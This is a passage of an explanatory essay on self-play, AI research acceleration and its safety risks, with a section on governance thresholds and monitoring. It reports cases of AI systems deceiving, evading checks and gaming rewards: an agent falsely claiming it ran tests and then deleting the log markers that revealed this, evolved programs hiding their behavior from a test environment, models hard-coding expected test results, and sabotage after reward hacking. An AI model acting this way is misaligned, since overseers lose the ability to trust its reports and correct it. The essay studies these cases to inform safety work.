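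Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It has raised $1.1 billion, which shows that investors take the idea seriously but is not evidence that the method works.

### Byrnes on a better learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, draws a much stronger conclusion from AlphaZero. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models owe most of their ability to imitating people, which takes them quickly to a high level but leaves them near the limit of existing human knowledge. He expects somebody to discover a different learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, that would have to work its way up to human understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero did. He thinks most of the difficulty would come before human level, as he believes it did for AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to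 reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to go far beyond it.

He thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research and between zero and two calendar years. He also thinks training might need only about one gaming graphics card. He expects this sharp rise even without recursive self-improvement, which would shorten it further.

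One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes answers that the human brain is proof that one exists. He concedes that very profitable inventions rarely appear long after they first became possible, but cites wheels on suitcases as an exception.

Christiano's view of takeoff suggests another objection, that developers can add computing power, run more copies and increase speed before an AI reaches human level, so these advantages need not all arrive at once afterward. Byrnes replies that a slow takeoff requires a specific bottleneck that lets the new AI become impressive but then holds it back for years, and he cannot think of one.

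The time needed to gather evidence from the world might slow the rise of general AI. AlphaZero could go past human level without pausing because its simulator worked equally well at every level of play. A scientist who has absorbed everything in the journals has to run experiments to learn more. Byrnes accepts that his superintelligence would not start out knowing everything, but he expects it to learn very quickly, for instance by mastering cryptocurrency in a day of reading and trying out code. However, people have already documented cryptocurrency, and computers respond at once. How much further reasoning alone could take an AI is unknown, and AlphaZero offers little evidence either way.

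### Two loops compared

Self-play and AI research done by AI are both loops, but they can produce very different rates of progress.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on routes beyond human-level AI, describes the difference in biological terms. In a "genetic" loop, AI systems improve the code, chips and designs of their successors. In a "memetic" loop, they produce data from which their successors learn. The report puts AlphaZero in the memetic group because its games improved while its algorithm and hardware stayed the same. A third kind of loop, "cooperative", works through division of labor among many systems. The report calls all three recursive improvement, which is a broader use of the term than Schmidhuber's.

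A formula from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helps to compare the loops:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of effective work that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Economists' models of research make this more exact. If A is the system's ability, a simple version is

percentage growth rate of A = k × A^(f − b)

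Here k is a constant, f measures how much a better system adds to the work of improving it, and b measures how quickly further gains get harder. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(b − f) times as long as the one before, so progress slows down if f is smaller than b and accelerates if f is larger.

For self-play on a fixed set of chips, f is zero because the program does not write a better learning algorithm or build faster chips. A stronger Go program does provide a stronger opponent to train against, but measurements of how strength grows with computing already include that benefit. In Hex, playing strength grew roughly as computing to the power of 1.3, so b is about 1/1.3, or 0.77.

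The table below keeps that value of b and changes only f. It assumes that the first doubling takes one month in every case.

| Doubling | Self-play, f = 0 | Partial feedback, f = 0.5 | Full feedback, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 2nd | 1.7 months | 1.2 months | 0.85 months |
| 5th | 8.4 months | 2.1 months | 0.53 months |
| 10th | 121 months | 5.4 months | 0.24 months |

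The tenth doubling takes ten years with self-play alone and about a week with full feedback. With full feedback, the formula gives unlimited ability in just under seven months. No real system could follow the formula that far, because chips, energy and the time experiments take would limit it.

The middle column shows that feedback does not always cause acceleration. If AI research depends equally on researchers and computing, and only the researchers improve, f is 0.5. Each doubling then takes 20% longer than the last.

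The value of b comes from a board game, and the true values for AI research are very uncertain. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organization, modeled a case in which AI does all research on AI software while the supply of chips stays fixed. They used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the equivalent of f/b, with a central estimate of 1.2. Progress accelerates only if the ratio is above 1, so their range includes both outcomes. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, discussed a newer economic model of the same question.

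Some systems have begun to raise f above zero. AlphaEvolve cut the training time of the model it runs on by 1%, and SPADE writes its own training environments. These are small steps, and Genewein and colleagues list several things that could hold back larger ones. Digital researchers would still have to wait for the results of ever larger experiments, and factories cannot make better chips arbitrarily fast. They also describe an "evaluation problem", in which a loop may stall or go wrong unless somebody can reliably measure general ability, even above human level. Go does not have this problem because its rules decide the winner at any level of play.

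### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The best recent evidence on the research loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

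Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 for the speedup, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less specialized for tests than its competitors' models.

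METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. He adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

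Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions.

Estimates based on individual researchers vary more. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued from this that coding agents had more than doubled what each researcher gets done. His argument assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes surveys in which Anthropic researchers estimated that one model had made them about twice as productive and a later one about four times. Todd doubts the higher figure because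 people tend to overestimate such gains, and cites Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times.

Overall progress speeds up by less than productivity does, because it also depends on computing. If the two matter equally, a 1.6-fold gain in productivity makes progress √1.6 times as fast, an increase of about 26%. A fourfold gain would make it twice as fast. Todd wrote before METR's assessment, and the models have improved since then.

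METR's estimate shows that the research loop has started to work, but it does not show that f is larger than b. AI could double the pace of research once without speeding it up any further. For a takeoff to sustain itself, each improvement must speed up the next by more than the growing difficulty of the problems slows it down. Evidence of that would be a pace that keeps rising from one generation of models to the next. Even a single doubling would bring two years of improvement in one, leaving people less time to keep up.

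### Did self-play cause the recent advances in mathematics and coding?

AI systems have improved greatly at mathematics and coding since 2025. Both subjects suit self-play because a proof checker or a test can score the results, but the public evidence does not establish that the method behind AlphaZero is producing the rapid gains in these broader fields.

Genewein and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks has begun to play a major role in training language models. They report that over the past year, the later stages of training have started to use as much computing as the initial training on text, or more. But training on a synthetic task counts as self-play only if a copy or earlier version of the system sets the task. People can also write the tasks, adapt them from existing problems or generate them with a fixed program. The leading developers have not said how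 much of their training uses each kind.

AlphaProof is a partial exception, since Google DeepMind has described its training in detail, but it is self-play only in a loose sense.

The advances are consistent with a weaker version of the argument from Go. Where a computer can easily check answers, reinforcement learning can take AI far beyond the human examples it started from. This applies to much of mathematics and software, including some of the work of building AI, but not yet to running a company or testing a drug, where results arrive slowly and people may disagree about what counts as success.

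## What safety risks does this training carry, and would current checks catch them?

Training by competition strengthens whatever behavior wins, which is sometimes deception or getting around the rules. When a system also writes its own tasks, people know less about what it is learning. Theory suggests that training on a wide variety of tasks may teach a model to pursue reward for its own sake. But self-play has also made some models harder to misuse and their answers easier to check. Most laws and company policies are based on total computing or on finished models, so they could miss a capability gain that takes only days.

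### Competition strengthens whatever wins

Poker programs learn to bluff through self-play because bluffing is part of good poker. Cicero, Meta's 2022 program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, was meant to be honest. It combined a language model trained on human players' messages with a strategy component that used self-play. Park and colleagues (2023) nevertheless documented a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move against England and then promised England its support. Human players do this too, so self-play may not be the cause.

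Batu El and James Zou tested the effect of competition more directly in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They trained language models with 8 billion weights to win over simulated audiences and measured what else changed.

| Contest | Gain in success | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Election campaigns | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
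| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The audiences were also language models, so real people might reward different things.

Evolutionary training has produced some of the clearest cases of a system defeating a check. The biologist Charles Ofria once evolved small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from copying themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that had sped up. The copying rate rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognize the test environment's inputs and stop copying there. When Ofria made the test inputs look like the normal ones, programs evolved that used their speed-up only some of the time, so some of them passed the test.

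In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, an agent sometimes reported that it had run tests when it had not. Zhang, Hu and colleagues rewarded agents for avoiding this and used markers in the logs to detect it. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which the researchers noticed because they had kept a record of every change.

Reinforcement learning produces such behavior without competition between copies. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate flaws, such as a reward the model could tamper with or a score it gave itself. Models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists similar habits in current AI systems, including writing the expected test results directly into code and playing down problems.

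*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reviews mixed evidence on whether a model that learns to exploit flaws also starts to misbehave in other ways. In a 2025 Anthropic study, models that learned to cheat in the company's real coding environments also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users. The UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, which cheated reliably but showed the wider misbehavior much less consistently. Anthropic found three measures that worked against the wider misbehavior: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and telling the model during training that the exploit was acceptable, so that it did not associate the exploit with bad behavior in general.

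### The argument from natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety extends the worry from single training runs to the whole industry. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, since companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and keep those that sell or perform best. Hendrycks expects competition to favor systems that deceive people and gather power, because careful developers will lose ground to less careful ones.

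Even a small advantage can spread quickly. Suppose 20% of the copies in an evolutionary run are deceptive, and each of these leaves 1.2 times as many descendants as an honest copy. Then

odds of deception after n generations = 0.25 × 1.2ⁿ

After 10 generations the odds are about 1.5, so 61% of the copies are deceptive. After 20 generations, 91% are.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development is more like breeding domestic animals. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, and have often chosen docile ones. Developers can likewise select for obedience, even in a ruthless market, if their customers want it. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

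If developers in the example above find and delete a fraction c of the deceptive copies in each generation, the factor 1.2 becomes 1.2 × (1 − c), and deception dies out once c is above one sixth. A fairly poor check would be enough if it kept catching the same fraction. But it might catch less over time because, as with Ofria's programs, selection also favors whatever the check misses.

Self-play in a laboratory is closer to breeding than to natural selection, because people choose the score and can stop the run. But they select only for what the score measures. For example, KataGo's developers wanted a program without blind spots, but selecting for the score they used left it with a serious one.

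### Tasks that nobody has read

People who write training problems know roughly what the problems teach, but when a proposer model writes them, people see at most a sample. Reading DeepMind's 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof at one a minute, without a break, would take about 150 years.

The best-known warning sign comes from Absolute Zero, where a Llama model wrote in its reasoning during training that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment". The remark is less alarming in context, because the model's job as proposer was to write a program whose output would be hard to predict. One odd remark from a small model is not evidence of a plan, but Yu and colleagues point out that self-play could strengthen such reasoning over many rounds if nothing outside the loop corrects it. The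 rewards in these systems usually depend on the final answer, so any reasoning that leads to a right answer becomes more likely.

There is better evidence that safety training wears off. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of self-improving system and found that models trained on self-generated tasks, including Absolute Zero's, generally became less safe. The largest decline they reported occurred without any training, in a coding agent that kept a memory of its earlier work. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

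Self-play may not cause all of this. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless, human-written data can also weaken its refusals. Any training without safety examples seems to have some of this effect, and self-play runs are usually long and include none. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a group of AI agents can't stay as safe as it was if it keeps evolving without outside correction. The argument covers only fully closed systems, so it doesn't apply to those that mix in safety examples or human feedback.

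When a model also supplies its own reward, it becomes hard to predict how training will change it. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a model with 2 billion weights answered questions, mostly about itself, and then chose its own reward from 0 to 9. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order. Some runs produced a model that claimed to have feelings, one produced a loyal supporter of "the Party", and another produced a model that praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls it a toy project, and larger models with written scoring criteria would probably drift less.

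A separate judge can pass on traits that nobody intended. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which judges with a hidden preference, such as for one animal over another, scored a model's answers on an unrelated task involving numbers. The model sometimes picked up the preference from the scores alone. The effects were small, and in one pairing the model moved away from the judge's preference. Reading the tasks and answers would not reveal a trait passed on this way. This matters for self-play because the judge is often a copy of the model being trained.

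### Does varied training favor reward-seeking?

A reward-seeker is a model that habitually works out what will score well and does that, whether or not it is what people wanted. During training it may look the same as a model that does the task. The difference appears when scoring well no longer requires doing what people wanted, for example when the model believes nobody will check its work.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

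If 100,000 training attempts are split evenly across 10 environments, each gets 10,000, enough for the model to learn that environment's particular tricks. With 10,000 environments, each gets only 10. But a habit of working out what the scorer rewards may be useful in every environment, so all 100,000 attempts can still reinforce it.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In it, every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and both approaches improve with practice and partly carry over to other environments. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage in skill and carries over at least as well as the alternative, adding environments eventually makes it dominant, even if it was very rare at first. *Physics of RL* describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic, such as that getting better at the task itself doesn't help the reward-seeking approach at all. A reader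 also pointed out that arithmetic works across many environments without being reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore favor useful general skills too, and the theory does not establish whether these skills or reward-seeking would gain more in a real system.

The newer framework was tested on several models and training setups, but the link between variety and reward-seeking is still a theoretical prediction. The closest evidence from a leading company's model concerns the amount of training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Each version learned from invented documents that its grader wanted one thing and that someone else, such as its users, wanted another. The researchers then measured which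 side each version took, and found that later versions sided more with the grader.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a small replication from December 2026, vigji found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model. So reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect, though Olmo's training may differ from o3's in many ways.

Self-play training of language models levels off partly because it loses variety. Systems like SPADE try to prevent this by writing ever more kinds of environment, but if the prediction is right, that variety might make reward-seeking more likely.

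Training can also teach good habits that generalize. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved models on safety tests outside those scenarios. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but found much weaker effects on others. The method isn't self-play, but a proposer could in principle write scenarios that reward honesty as easily as ones that reward correct code.

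### Self-play as a safety method

The most direct safety use is to have one copy of a model attack another. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues had a single model alternate between writing requests designed to get a harmful answer and responding to them, while a separate model judged the result. Their attacker found 21.8% more varied attacks than one that trained against a fixed defender. The defender was 65.5% more robust on one set of attacks than a model that had trained against a fixed attacker. OpenAI applies the same principle when it trains its browser agent against an automated attacker.

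In theory, a defender that reaches a Nash equilibrium of this game responds safely to every attack the attacker could make. KataGo is a reason for caution, since new adversaries still defeated it after nine rounds of attack and defense had made it harder to beat. A defender also learns to resist only what the judge recognizes as harmful.

Prover and verifier games are meant to make answers easier to check. In a 2024 OpenAI experiment, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a strong model in two roles. As a helpful prover, it wrote correct solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller verifier would accept. As a sneaky prover, it wrote wrong solutions meant to fool the verifier. The verifier was trained to tell the two apart. Over time, the helpful solutions became easier for people to check under time pressure. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers, people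 made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging the most heavily optimized solutions. However, the model gained only about half as much accuracy from the game as it did from training for correctness alone.

Debate uses a contest between two copies of a model to help a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, with self-play in Go as a model. The copies argue for different answers, in the hope that a lie will be harder to defend than to expose. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this on questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges' accuracy was 88% with debates, compared with 60% without them, and language-model judges' accuracy was 76%, compared with 48%. Those debaters had not learned through self-play. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters that way in the same year, and the judge's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage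 points. Training a single model to persuade the judge, with no opponent, brought no such improvement.

Competition can reward honesty when an opponent has a reason to expose lies and the judge can follow the argument. In El and Zou's contests, each model gained only by pleasing the audience, so it got no reward for pointing out a rival's false claims.

### What the computing rules count

Several laws use the amount of computing that went into training an AI model to decide whether it needs special attention. Self-play uses most of its computing to generate training data. AlphaZero's chess run used 5,000 chips to play games and only 64, of a newer type, to update the network. A rule that counted only the updates would miss nearly all the computing in that run.

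| Rule | Threshold in arithmetic operations | Reinforcement learning | Generating training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and 2025 guidelines | 10²⁵ | Counts, as a method of improving the model | Counts |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Counts by name | Not mentioned |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Follows California's definition | Not mentioned |

The EU's rules cover self-play best, because they count all the computing meant to improve a model before release and give synthetic data as an example. Under California's law, computing used for games or attempts within a reinforcement-learning run should count as part of that run. But if one model wrote a million environments and a developer then trained a different model on them, the developer could argue that the first model's computing doesn't count. The law applies only to models trained on "a broad data set", so a developer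 might also be able to dispute whether it covers a model that learned entirely from self-play.

The thresholds are too high, which is a bigger problem than what they count. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, in many cases far less. These included models that led the field, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run used about a thirtieth of that, though no law of this kind would cover a program that only plays Go.

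None of these rules is based on how fast a model improves. EU law gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model reaches the threshold. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of their risk assessments for models in internal use, normally every three months. A self-play run could start and finish between two of those summaries.

### Company thresholds for self-improvement

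The leading companies have their own policies for AI that speeds up AI research. These are the thresholds from the 2025 versions, some of which the companies have since revised:

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |
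| Anthropic | Can do all the work of a junior remote researcher | Two years of average progress from 2018 to 2024 within one year |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Can replace any team of AI researchers at a similar cost |

These thresholds all concern the research loop, which is the right one to watch for a sustained takeoff. But a model could make a large jump in capability through self-play without doing any research, and so without crossing any of them. The companies would then have to rely on their separate tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons.

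Some thresholds are also slow to detect faster progress. OpenAI can confirm "several months" of it only after those months have passed, so it pairs that measure with one based on what the AI can do. The evidence is already ambiguous. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Although this looks close to two years of progress in one, it does not show that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, because METR uses a different measure and a later baseline.

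### A limit based on predicting text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit. It applies to pretraining, a language model's initial training on text. The standard measures of how well a model predicts text are

loss = the average of −log(the probability the model gave to the next piece of text)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He argued that perplexity sums up broad ability in one figure, doesn't max out as ordinary tests do, and is available before the riskier stage of reinforcement learning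 begins.

The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the idea in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but pointed out that the score covers only pretraining and is hard to compare between companies that divide text into pieces differently. OpenAI's own figures show that the score can miss a lot, with little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

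Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
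| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Reinforcement learning accounted for most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game. As 机器之心 reports, a developer could change how pretraining ends so that the loss looks worse without weakening the final product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this.

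Kaplan's last objection matters most for self-play. He thinks that if companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, which would be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments, and intense training can magnify a single mistake in one reward. As preliminary evidence that stronger pretraining helps, he compared four Claude models that went through similar later training. Their score for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. But the largest was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason.

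Pachocki's side also has a good argument. Models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

A limit on loss would mostly fail to restrict self-play, because developers usually apply self-play after pretraining. A company could stop pretraining at the agreed loss and then run a proposer and solver for as long as it liked. The limit would cover self-play better if self-play replaced some of pretraining, as in the zero-data experiments, because that kind of self-play also lowers the loss on text. Kaplan's own proposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up research.

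### Earlier warning during training

The simplest improvement is to test a model at intervals during training instead of only at the end. If DeepMind had tested AlphaGo Zero after the first 25,000 games of its three-day run and again each time the total doubled, it would have run eight tests, the last two after about 24 and 47 hours. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee at 36 hours, so the final test would have detected this about 11 hours late. A test every six hours would have detected it at once, but would have missed most of the early climb if training had been ten times as fast. Scheduling tests by both time and the amount of computing used covers both cases.

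Developers could also compare each result with the one they predicted. In small board games, playing strength rises so regularly with computing power that a sharp departure from the trend would be easy to see. Dangerous abilities in language models have no equally dependable trend, so a developer would have to estimate one from many small tests during earlier runs.

Developers can find warning signs in the tasks that the training generates. In Bailey and colleagues' Lean experiments, the proposer filled its theorems with "or", which a simple count would have revealed. Wang and colleagues designed their measure, learnable information gain, to detect when a loop is running out of new things to learn. A gain that stayed high could also be a warning, because it would suggest that the loop was still producing something new, but it would not show whether the new skill was useful or dangerous.

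Developers can look for changes in a model's aims by repeating the same safety tests on versions saved during training, as the study of o3 did. The tests have to start early, because OpenAI found that by the end of one reinforcement-learning run, the model reasoned so elaborately about how it was being graded that researchers could not always tell whether it thought it was in a test. Developers can also train an adversary against each saved version, since ordinary test scores would never have shown KataGo's weakness. For systems that judge their own work, Yu and colleagues suggest rescoring random samples with a trusted evaluator and holding back the batch if the two sets of scores differ too much.

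If companies did all of this privately, outsiders would have to trust them. In July 2026 Apollo Research called for third parties to assess training runs as a standard part of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, with access to unreleased models. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model for research on AI capabilities. The wait leaves time for tests after a training run has finished, but a model could pass through several levels of ability during the run, before the wait begins.
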